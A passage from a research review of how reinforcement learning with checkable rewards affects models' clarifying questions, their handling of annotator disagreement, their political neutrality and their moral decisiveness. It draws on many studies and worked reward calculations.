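| Fine-tuned on examples only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When training included a user but rewarded only the final answer, the model asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous queries, even though asking could have increased its reward. This is likely because the fine-tuned model almost never asked, so there were few questions to reinforce. The ambiguity bonus raised the rate most, probably because it also penalized the model for not asking.

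Using information gain improved the clarifying questions. In one example, an untrained model asked the user for "more context", received a restatement of the query and gave the wrong figure. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The small model's reward is the increase in the probability of the user's true goal, and saying nothing earns 0. Their simulated user reveals details only in response to specific, relevant questions. With a more forthcoming user, the model could earn the reward by asking anything.

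Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate on retail and airline tasks from 23.6% to about 27%. (The paper reports a gain of 3.7 points, but its figures for the five agents average 3.4.) The trained model asked 1.2 questions per task, while a larger, untrained model asked 2.6 and slightly lowered the success rate. At least one agent had little room to improve, since it completed only 18% of the tasks even when its prompt contained the user's full intent, compared with 15.4% when it worked from the vague request.

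Trinh and colleagues used an even simpler reward for a 32-billion-parameter model. A question about a missing detail earned 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1. The model also earned up to 1 for the share of missing details it found. Even without that bonus, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model found more of the details, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although there were only 30 test tasks of each kind. The reward came from an automatic check, so this is an example of RLVR teaching a model to ask questions.

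### Too many questions

A developer might reasonably prefer a model that seldom asks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that needless questions interrupt a conversation and make it worse for the user. An agent that stops to ask a question while its user is asleep may also sit idle until morning.

Only about 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so CIGAsk's needless questions add up quickly. At the rates in the table, the full method would ask a question on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous queries in every 100, and on about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly three in five of the queries it asked about would have needed no question. Adding information gain to the ambiguity bonus raised the rate of asking on clear queries from 16.7% to 26.0%, possibly because a helpful reply earns some reward even when the query was clear.

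CIGAsk asked a clarifying question on only 9.4% of a sample of queries from Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. Li, Wu and Meng present this as restraint. But AmbigQA's queries also come from Natural Questions, and its annotators judged more than half of them ambiguous, so CIGAsk may have failed to ask about many ambiguous queries.

Extra questions can also make an agent less successful. As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, average success first rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

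Asking only when necessary requires a good way to detect ambiguity. Yang and colleagues have several models answer the same query and treat disagreement between their answers as a sign that the query needs clarification. But models also disagree when they lack the knowledge to answer, and they can agree because they all make the same assumption. Nahum and colleagues therefore count the readings a model can find, without having it answer any of them. This raised the average AUROC for detecting ambiguity from 0.61 to 0.63, which is still not far above chance.

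If a model can't reliably tell when a question is necessary, stating its assumption is often safer. A clarifying question inconveniences every user, while a correction inconveniences only those whose meaning the model got wrong. In the earlier example, stating the assumption is better than asking as long as a correction is less than about three times as much trouble as a question. Correcting a date or a short piece of code usually meets that condition. Correcting a program that took all night to build, or an email that has already been sent, probably doesn't.

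The training methods mostly leave out the option of answering with a stated assumption. CIGAsk applies a 0.3 penalty when a model answers an ambiguous query without asking, even if it clearly states what it assumed. None of these experiments measured how much a question burdens a real user, because no people took part in the conversations. Developers would need to know this to decide how often a model should ask.

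Simulated users also start with a definite intention, which serves as the answer key. A real person looking for gift ideas may not have thought about a budget until the model asks.

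## Annotator disagreement reduced to a single label

For many checkable questions, such as whether a comment is hateful or which of two replies is more helpful, the answer key records people's judgments. Developers pay annotators to label these items, and competent annotators often give the same item different labels. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) attributes this variation to disagreement, subjectivity and items with several plausible answers.

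*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes how organizers usually collect the labels for an answer key. A single annotator labels most of the items, often more than 90%. Several people label the rest so that the organizers can measure agreement, which they treat as a sign of quality. If one kind of item keeps causing disagreement, the organizers add instructions for it. When an item has several labels, the most common one usually goes into the key.

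A majority vote produces the same key whether annotators split 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. It discards the size of the minority, who was in it and any reasons they gave. With few annotators, it may not find the majority view. If 60% of a large population would say "yes", a random panel of five will produce a majority for "no" 32% of the time. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of labels settled only with about 15 annotators per sentence.

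Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field is still in a "consensus trap", treating annotator disagreement as technical noise.

### Four reasons why annotators disagree

Some annotators are careless. For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) showed online workers pairs of sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. They compared each worker's ratings with those of everyone else who had rated the same pairs, and discarded all the ratings from 14 of the 509 workers because the match was so poor.

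Other disagreements come from ambiguous items. Aroyo and Welty asked people which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence said that antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" as the relation between antibiotics and typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't clearly say so. Annotators all agreed on another sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment.

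Unclear guidelines can also divide annotators who understand the sentence. Another sentence linked gadolinium agents to a disease seen in patients with kidney failure. Annotators had to choose between "cause" and "side effect", which even most experts couldn't tell apart when reading a sentence. More detailed instructions don't always help. One set of guidelines from 2002 required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, annotators must label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the capital as placing her in the capital. They will agree with one another, but on a label that contradicts an obvious reading of the sentence.

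Annotators may also disagree because they apply different values. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post on the social network Gab about "the minority that will outbreed you". Annotators split evenly on whether it was hate speech. Two people can interpret such a post the same way and still disagree about how hostile a statement must be to count as hate speech. The split alone doesn't prove that this happened, since some annotators may have been unsure whom the post was about.

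Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether random error could explain the disagreement in their data. They started with 50 ratings for each of 500 sentence pairs, and 496 pairs remained after they removed unreliable ratings. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One model assumed a single true value with random error around it, and the other allowed several clusters of opinion. For most pairs, the two models predicted the ten unseen ratings equally well. Where they differed, the model with several clusters was usually better. The disagreement also persisted when they collected more ratings or gave raters more context, so people do hold different views about some pairs.

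### Five annotators who split 3 to 2

Suppose five annotators judge whether a comment is rude. Three say "yes" and two say "no", so the answer key records the majority label, "yes". A model that answers "yes" with probability h gets an average reward of h, so its reward is highest when it always answers "yes". The best description of the annotators' judgments is that 60% of them said "yes", but a checker that accepts only "yes" or "no" gives that reply a reward of 0.

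A developer might try to preserve the minority by picking one of the five labels at random as the key each time the question comes up. The average reward is then

0.6h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.4 + 0.2h

This also rises with h. A model that said "yes" 60% of the time would earn 0.52, while one that always said "yes" would earn 0.6. A right-or-wrong reward therefore favours the majority answer even when every annotator's label is equally likely to be the key.

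The result changes if the model states a share and the developer scores it against all five labels. With the Brier score, the average penalty for a stated share q is 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q², which is smallest at q = 0.6.

| Reply | Reward, majority key | Average reward, random annotator's label as key | Average Brier penalty over the five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" every time | 1 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
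| "Yes" 60% of the time, "no" otherwise | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| "60% would say yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

(The last column counts "yes" as a share of 100% and "no" as 0%.)

The Brier score helps only if the developer has kept the individual labels. If the model is scored against the majority label, the penalty is (1 − q)², where q is the probability it gives that label, so it scores best by stating 100%. As Ni and colleagues point out, a model that is completely confident of the majority label on a 60–40 item has no calibration error but misses the disagreement.

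### Reasoning models asked to predict the split

Ni and colleagues tested how well models can estimate the share of annotators who would choose a label. They used five datasets: one on hate speech on Gab, one on preferences between chatbot replies, and three on whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The researchers gave the models the original annotation guidelines and a reminder that people might disagree.

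The 60 setups combine five model sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, with three kinds of reasoning, two ways of obtaining the share, and prompts with or without examples. To vary the reasoning, the researchers used an ordinary chat model that answered at once, the same model reasoning step by step first, and a reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They either asked for the share directly or asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. Asking directly worked much better, so the results below use that method.

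The study has two main measures:

- Variance correlation tests whether a model expects disagreement on the right items. If a share p of annotators say "yes", the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 3-to-2 split and 0 for a unanimous vote. The measure is the correlation between the predicted and actual variances.
- Distributional alignment is the average distance between the predicted and actual shares, so lower is better.

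A model can accurately predict the variance of annotators' answers on a binary label while badly mispredicting the share who chose each answer. If 60% of annotators answered "yes" and the model predicts 40%, it has the variance exactly right, but its predicted share is off by 20 percentage points and it has the wrong majority.

The researchers tested 1,000 random items from each dataset and 200 high-disagreement items, on which at least a third of the annotators, and no fewer than two, disagreed with the majority. They made 50 comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones.

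| Test | Comparisons won by reasoning models |
|---|---|
| Distance from the true share, high-disagreement items | 18% |
| Distance from the true share, random items | 62% |
| Variance correlation, random items | 40% |
| Predicting the majority label, random items | 36% |

Ni and colleagues conclude from the 18% win rate that RLVR-style reasoning significantly harms the prediction of disagreement when disagreement is high. Their detailed scores match these win rates if a reasoning model won only by beating both of the ordinary model's results, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Under that rule, three equally good methods would each win about a third of the time, so 18% is still poor, but 40% is unremarkable and 62% is a clear success.

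The differences in distance are also modest. These are averages over the five datasets and both kinds of prompt, and over all model sizes for the first three rows:

| Method | Distance, random items | Distance, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, answering at once | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Ordinary model, reasoning step by step | 0.239 | 0.225 |
| Reasoning model | 0.230 | 0.255 |
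| ModernBERT, a small model trained on human labels | 0.195 | 0.156 |

On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models had about as much error as ordinary models that didn't reason. Each of these items has a true share between one third and two thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.167 and would beat all three kinds of large model. This test therefore favours any model that tends to predict a split, whether or not it can identify the items that divide people.

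DeepSeek-R1 seems to predict less disagreement in general. Ni and colleagues examined 40 items on which R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 made very different predictions, and V3 usually predicted the more even split. This difference helps V3 on items chosen for disagreement and R1 on random items, where annotators mostly agree. The variance correlation better tests whether a model can tell the two kinds of item apart, and it does not differ significantly between the models.

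R1 mostly assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3 considered how people from different backgrounds might react. For a post attacking "the left", R1 reasoned that the left isn't a protected group, and V3 reasoned that people on the left might take offence. But the ordinary models also reacted to superficial features such as capital letters. One of them predicted that 60% of annotators would call the post "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech. Its reasoning counterpart predicted 30%, and the true figure was zero.

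The study is weak evidence about whether RLVR is a cause. Four of its five "RLVR" models were distilled from R1 rather than trained with RLVR. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter model was a later version of Tülu 3, whose training includes RLVR. Only the largest pair, R1 and V3, includes a reasoning model trained with RLVR, and the two also differ in other stages of their training.

Step-by-step reasoning itself is probably not the cause, since it improved the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons on high-disagreement items. Longer reasoning rarely made a significant difference for the reasoning models.

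### Training on the whole distribution

ModernBERT did better than the large models on most of the datasets because it had learned from the shares themselves. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared this kind of training, called soft-label training, with training on majority labels. They trained small classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. For the 3-to-2 comment, soft-label training minimizes

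−[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)]

where q is the probability of "yes". The minimum is at q = 0.6. The classifier would also learn 60% if it saw one randomly chosen annotator's label at a time, because the average loss is the same. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two ways of presenting the labels. A right-or-wrong reward computed from the same random labels would push a model to 100%, so the choice of loss or reward matters as well as the choice of labels.

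The table below shows accuracy and KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the shares of annotators who chose each label, and is zero when the two match.

| Dataset | Labels per item | KL divergence, majority → soft labels | Accuracy, majority → soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 0.367 → 0.319 | 51.8% → 55.3% |
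| POPQUORN (politeness) | 6.7 on average | 0.430 → 0.361 | 52.0% → 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, harder images | 50 | 0.596 → 0.406 | 78.5% → 78.1% |

Soft labels brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments without significantly reducing accuracy on any dataset. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but their figures give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, which average 20%. The classifiers' uncertainty also matched the annotators' more closely, although on ChaosNLI the correlation rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

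They also claim that reversing the two distributions in the KL formula would make the classifier collapse onto the most common label. This is wrong, because the divergence in either direction reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match.

Reinforcement learning needs more care than this, because the usual algorithm can defeat a reward designed to preserve disagreement. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, give each answer the following reward:

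2 × (share of people who gave this answer) − (share of the other answers in the group that match it)

The second term penalizes repetition. If the model samples two answers about the rude comment, the rewards are:

| The two answers | Rewards | Advantages after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| Yes, no | 1.2, 0.8 | +0.2, −0.2 |
| No, no | −0.2, −0.2 | 0, 0 |

The average reward is highest when the model says "yes" 60% of the time. But the model learns only from pairs with one "yes" and one "no", and every such pair makes "yes" more probable, so it ends up always saying "yes". The repetition penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair and subtracting the mean cancels it. Larger groups only reduce the problem. By the paper's formula, a 60–40 split would lead the model to say "yes" 80% of the time with groups of four, 73%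 with groups of eight, and at least 70% with groups of any size.

Gao, Shi and colleagues correct this by crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, then tested it on 510 new questions. Before training, the squared error between the model's answers and the real national shares was 0.20. Standard training with pairs of answers raised the error to 0.49, and the model then gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 97% of test questions. Standard training with groups of eight gave an error of 0.18. The corrected method lowered it to 0.08 with pairs and to about the same level with groups of eight.

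This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can preserve a division of opinion when the reward and the algorithm both allow it. But a model that answers "yes" to 60% of users and "no" to the rest still gives each user one definite answer and no sign that people disagree. To convey the disagreement, each answer would have to include the share of people who hold each view or describe the competing views.

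### Learning how particular people label

A share also doesn't show who disagreed. The same 3-to-2 split can come from two annotators who always reject the same kinds of comment or from two who press the wrong button now and then.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators have recognizable habits. Four people had labelled the same sentence pairs and explained each choice. From a single label and explanation, a classifier could identify the person 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When 50 of a person's responses were averaged, it was right 96% of the time. The researchers then trained language models to imitate one annotator at a time, first by fine-tuning on that person's responses, then by training the model to prefer them to the other annotators' responses to the same item. They treat the other responses as valid, but less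 typical of that annotator.

In 2025, 15 teams entered a competition to predict both the share of annotators who chose each label and the label each annotator chose. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three leading systems predicted individual annotators' labels first, then added up those predictions to get the shares. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model ten examples of each annotator's earlier labels.

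How well a system can predict each annotator's labels depends on how much is known about that person. On a set of posts that 506 people had labelled for irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, hardly better than the 31.6% for always giving the most common label. On a set with only four annotators, who had also explained their choices, the best system got 12.4% wrong, compared with 34.5% for always giving the most common label. Every annotator in the tests was also in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system could predict the labels of someone new.

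One team borrowed a technique from mathematics, sampling many answers and keeping the one that scored best. Leonardelli and colleagues report that it transferred poorly, while averaging the answers reliably helped. This makes sense if the aim is to describe a range of opinions, because picking a single answer discards the range.

Training a separate model for every annotator takes a lot of compute, and most annotators label too few items to train one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes grouping annotators who tend to agree and giving each group its own majority label. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward, rewarding each of three models for matching the majority of its own group of annotators. The models also share a team reward if their majority answer matches the overall annotator majority. Each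 model still learns one answer per item, so the disagreement appears only as a difference between models.

All these methods need several labels per item, but developers could save money by collecting extra labels only where they expect disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found that a model can predict disagreement moderately well from the item alone. But the model often underestimated disagreement on items that split annotators into opposing groups, so developers who relied on it would miss some of the most divisive items.

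### Disagreement that comes from mistakes

Some minority labels are wrong, and a developer who preserves all of them will train the model on errors. Suppose five annotators label an item with an obvious answer, and each has a 10% chance of a careless mistake. About 7% of the time, two will be wrong, producing a 3-to-2 split. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, this happens about once in a thousand items. A 3-to-2 split is therefore good evidence of real disagreement only if the annotators are careful.

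A majority vote corrects many of these mistakes, but it also removes every legitimate minority view. Aroyo and Welty instead check each annotator's record. They set aside the most unclear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for those, and then flag people who consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other individual. A small group of like-minded annotators can avoid being flagged even if it is always outvoted.

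Asking annotators to review their labels is slower but more informative. Leonardelli and colleagues describe VariErr, a dataset built to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it later rejects it, and probably a reasonable alternative if the others accept it after reading the explanation.

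Expert annotators can also choose the wrong label. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences described a physician as the first to identify the relationship between hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the relation as "causes" because they knew it was true. Non-experts marked no relation because the sentence doesn't specify what the relationship is. The task was to label what the sentence expressed, so the experts' medical knowledge led them to the wrong label.

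Developers now face the same choice when language models do the grading. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two models score each answer during reinforcement learning. If their scores differ strongly, the method replaces the answer's reward with the group's average, so its advantage is zero. This protects training from unreliable scores. But two judges may also differ because an answer is good by one reasonable standard and bad by another, and the method treats that disagreement as an error too.

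## Moral, political and interpretive questions without an agreed answer

A count of annotators' votes can serve as an answer key for what annotators think, but not for whether voting should be compulsory, because majority support doesn't make a policy right. The claim that such a question has no answer key even in principle can mean any of three things.

A question may lack an agreed answer because there is no fact to find. In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess sees ghosts that may exist only in her mind. The text supports both readings, and if the text is all there is to go on, nothing makes one of them correct. Some philosophers think there is no fact to find in moral questions either.

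A question can also lack an agreed answer because there is a fact but no agreed method for finding it. Fish either feel pain or they don't, but researchers disagree about what behaviour or anatomy would show it.

Or the dispute may be about what a term means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) opens *Essentially Contested Concepts* with the example of someone claiming that a picture is painted in oils. Another person may object that the artist used tempera, but both agree on what makes something an oil painting. People who argue about art, democracy or social justice often lack that agreement, and each side thinks its own use of the word is correct.

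| Why there is no key | Example | A good reply | Does a stated confidence mean anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fact | Are the governess's ghosts real? | Gives the evidence for each reading and explains that the text leaves the matter open | No |
| No agreed method | Do fish feel pain? | Gives a tentative judgement and the kind of evidence behind it | Yes, though nobody can check it yet |
| Disputed terms | Is it democratic for judges to strike down a law that parliament passed? | Sets out the rival meanings of "democratic" and answers under each | Only after choosing a meaning |

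Asking what the user meant helps less with these questions than with a question about the quickest way to Cambridge. A user can explain what they mean by "democratic", but their opponent will still disagree about what democracy is.

A model also can't sort questions into these rows without taking a philosophical position. Someone who believes in moral facts will put the question of whether voting should be compulsory in the second row, and someone who thinks moral statements only express attitudes will put it in the first. A reply that explains what divides people is useful under either view.

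### Political questionnaires that require a choice

Many early tests of models' political views didn't let the models decline. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Its four options run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 studies that had given this test to language models used prompts meant to make the models pick an option.

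They then gave the test to ten chat models without that pressure. Four, including three of the four GPT versions, never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one about a quarter of the time. In the 100 invalid replies the researchers read, the model argued for both sides 63 times, argued for one side 22 times, and refused to answer only 6 times. When the prompt required a choice, the two versions of GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still hardly ever did.

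The forced answers were unstable. One version of GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the researchers had it write a blog post or an opinion piece with a clear stance, it went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions.

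All ten models came out before the first commercial reasoning models, so RLVR for reasoning doesn't explain these results. The prompt alone can make a model give a definite answer to a contested question, and ordinary chat training had probably already taught most of these models to avoid giving one.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed options as the only practical format for millions of responses, and cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. That consistency may hold for which way a model leans when it has to choose, but it doesn't show whether the model would have chosen a side without the options.

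The format still matters with newer models. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models rarely took a stance on plain political statements but committed themselves more in role-play, where most argued both sides and then settled on a compromise. When *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave models real Swiss referendum questions, they rarely abstained, even on the ten votes for which at least one major party made no recommendation. GPT-5.4 sided with the popular result in 97.9% of the referendums, and Grok in 60.4%. GPT-5.4 may have remembered some of the results from its training data, in which case it could have been answering the checkable question of how the Swiss voted.

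### Training models not to take sides

The fifth premise of the argument for forced closure is that nothing else in training offsets the effect of the reward. On political questions, developers try to offset it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward its Claude models for responses that fit a list of written character traits. One trait is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. Another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without offering personal opinions. This training needs no answer key, because the reward depends on how well a response fits the traits.

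Developers also have political reasons for this. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was stressing its neutrality while the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness by sending them pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two responses are equally helpful and well supported. On 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The Claude models ran with standing instructions that call for balance, so their scores may not be due to training alone. Turning on their extended reasoning didn't significantly improve the results.

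This score is a poor measure of forced closure, because a model could get 100% by writing two equally one-sided essays. A second measure, the share of responses that acknowledged an opposing view, was only 46% for Opus 4.1 and 31% for Llama 4, though many prompts asked for one-sided writing. The grading is also open to dispute, since Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

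OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring this bias. It penalizes a model for presenting political opinions as its own and for covering only one side when several legitimate views exist. The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, and scores run from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst-case score was 0.138 for the reasoning model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length. This difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower, both with and without extended reasoning, so a developer can get a reasoning model to hold back its opinions.

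Both companies wrote the tests and used their own models as graders, but the results are still fairly strong evidence against the fifth premise for political questions in finished products. They don't show how strongly RLVR pushed the models toward determinate answers during training.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these tests compares how often the same model takes sides before and after RLVR. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a related comparison using Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters whose developers released a copy from each training stage. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

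| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons at length) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (RLVR only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the narrowing in the reasoning version came from imitating traces written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The reasoning version's variety fell by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts used to test whether answers give only one perspective on contested topics. RLVR removed little variety by itself, but the training may have been too weak to do more, since the RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems and the base model had already solved 56%.

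The variety of a model's answers also doesn't show whether it takes sides. A model that always gave the cases for and against compulsory voting would show little variety, while one that argued "yes" half the time and "no" the other half would show a lot. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show which perspectives a model has lost.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) makes the broader claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that it compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any two answers to the same prompt will look alike. Some of the effect survived their re-examination, but they found that prompting could reliably increase variety, and they leave open whether the hivemind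 is real.

Another experiment trained models on contested questions as if they had answer keys. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer, then trained three base models using several sequences of methods. After every sequence, the models gave the better-represented group's answers at a higher rate than those answers appeared in the training examples.

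The models exaggerated least after the two training sequences that ended with GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm. The calculation for the rude comment would lead us to expect the opposite, because always giving the more common answer earns the most reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO had little to learn from, because earlier training had left the models giving nearly the same answer every time. This would also explain why GRPO sometimes couldn't remove a preference that a model already had, whatever mix of opinions the researchers used. Letting the models reason before they answered kept their opinions closer to the mix in the training data. But the models always had to choose an option, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would decline to take a side.

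A contested question becomes checkable if it asks what a particular person or party would answer. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each party or survey respondent in this way. The answer key is then valid for that party's or respondent's opinion, but it does not settle the policy question.

### Decisiveness without an answer key

A model can also become more decisive when its reward involves no answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 moral dilemmas from classic literature. A logic program had checked that no single action could satisfy the two duties in each dilemma. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, compared them in pairs and rewarded the ones it judged better argued.

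| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Recognized that a dilemma was ambiguous | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

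The model became firmer and more consistent, but its judgement didn't improve. Of the stylistic features the researchers measured, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should". In each training prompt, the researchers also told the model to argue from one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, which may have encouraged it to give verdicts.

Reasoning models often go through training with a judge model as well as RLVR. If judge models give higher scores to prose that sounds decisive, a finished model's firm manner on moral questions may come from that training rather than from RLVR.

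Reasoning itself seems to have little effect on moral verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five frontier models 100 scenarios, first with reasoning off or set to minimal and then with it on. The majority verdict changed on 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model. On the 21 scenarios that had divided the models, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Selection could explain part of this rise, since chance disagreements tend to shrink on a second test. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely moved, so it probably fell on some of the others. The prompt required a yes-or-no judgement, so the models could not leave a dilemma open.

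*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) applied RLVR methods to moral reasoning and found that high-scoring answers were more alike than those in mathematics. It concludes that methods designed to preserve variety aren't necessary. But the scoring scheme determines which answers score highly, so the similarity may reflect the scheme more than any moral agreement.

### False balance on settled questions

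Training a model not to take sides can lead to false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if informed people were divided on it. For example, a model misinforms its user if it gives the claim that vaccines cause autism as much space as the evidence against it.

Both developers have rules against this. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where there are multiple legitimate viewpoints. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* explains that a user's personal settings change how ChatGPT communicates facts but not the facts themselves. Someone still has to decide which questions lack a consensus or have multiple legitimate viewpoints, just as someone has to decide which questions to label "unanswerable".

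Tests that compare paired responses can reward false balance. If one side of an argument has much better evidence, a model that presents both sides as equally well supported exaggerates the weaker case, but a grader looking for symmetry will prefer its responses.

Many contested questions have settled parts. For example, compulsory voting raises turnout where governments enforce it, and a model should say so plainly even if it declines to recommend the policy.

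De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a related problem when they put four example answers in their model's prompt instead of training it. The model's verdicts became even more consistent than after training, but it called 32 of 587 easy moral scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without the examples and 3 after reinforcement learning.

### When an adviser should take a position

Declining to take sides has a drawback when somebody has to act. Suppose a woman asks whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. A balanced list of considerations may not help her decide. An adviser could instead suggest waiting three months because he is still safe at home, and add that another fall would change the advice. This differs from forced closure because the adviser explains the reason for the recommendation and what would change it. She can check the reason against what she knows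 and reject it if it's wrong. The list isn't perfectly neutral either, since whoever writes it decides what to include.

There is a good argument that a language model should be more restrained than a friend in giving opinions. The same model advises millions of people, so a slight lean could influence many decisions in the same direction. Anthropic's stated reason for even-handedness is the user's independence. This reason is strongest for elections and public policy, and weaker when the user asks for an opinion on a private decision.

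A position is also worth little if it depends on the wording of the question or on who asks. In nearly half of the cases De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested, their model sided with whichever party told the story. Such a model might advise the daughter to move her father, then advise the father to stay at home. Training it only to answer more firmly would make both replies more persuasive.

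## Premature closure in medical diagnosis, by clinicians and by models

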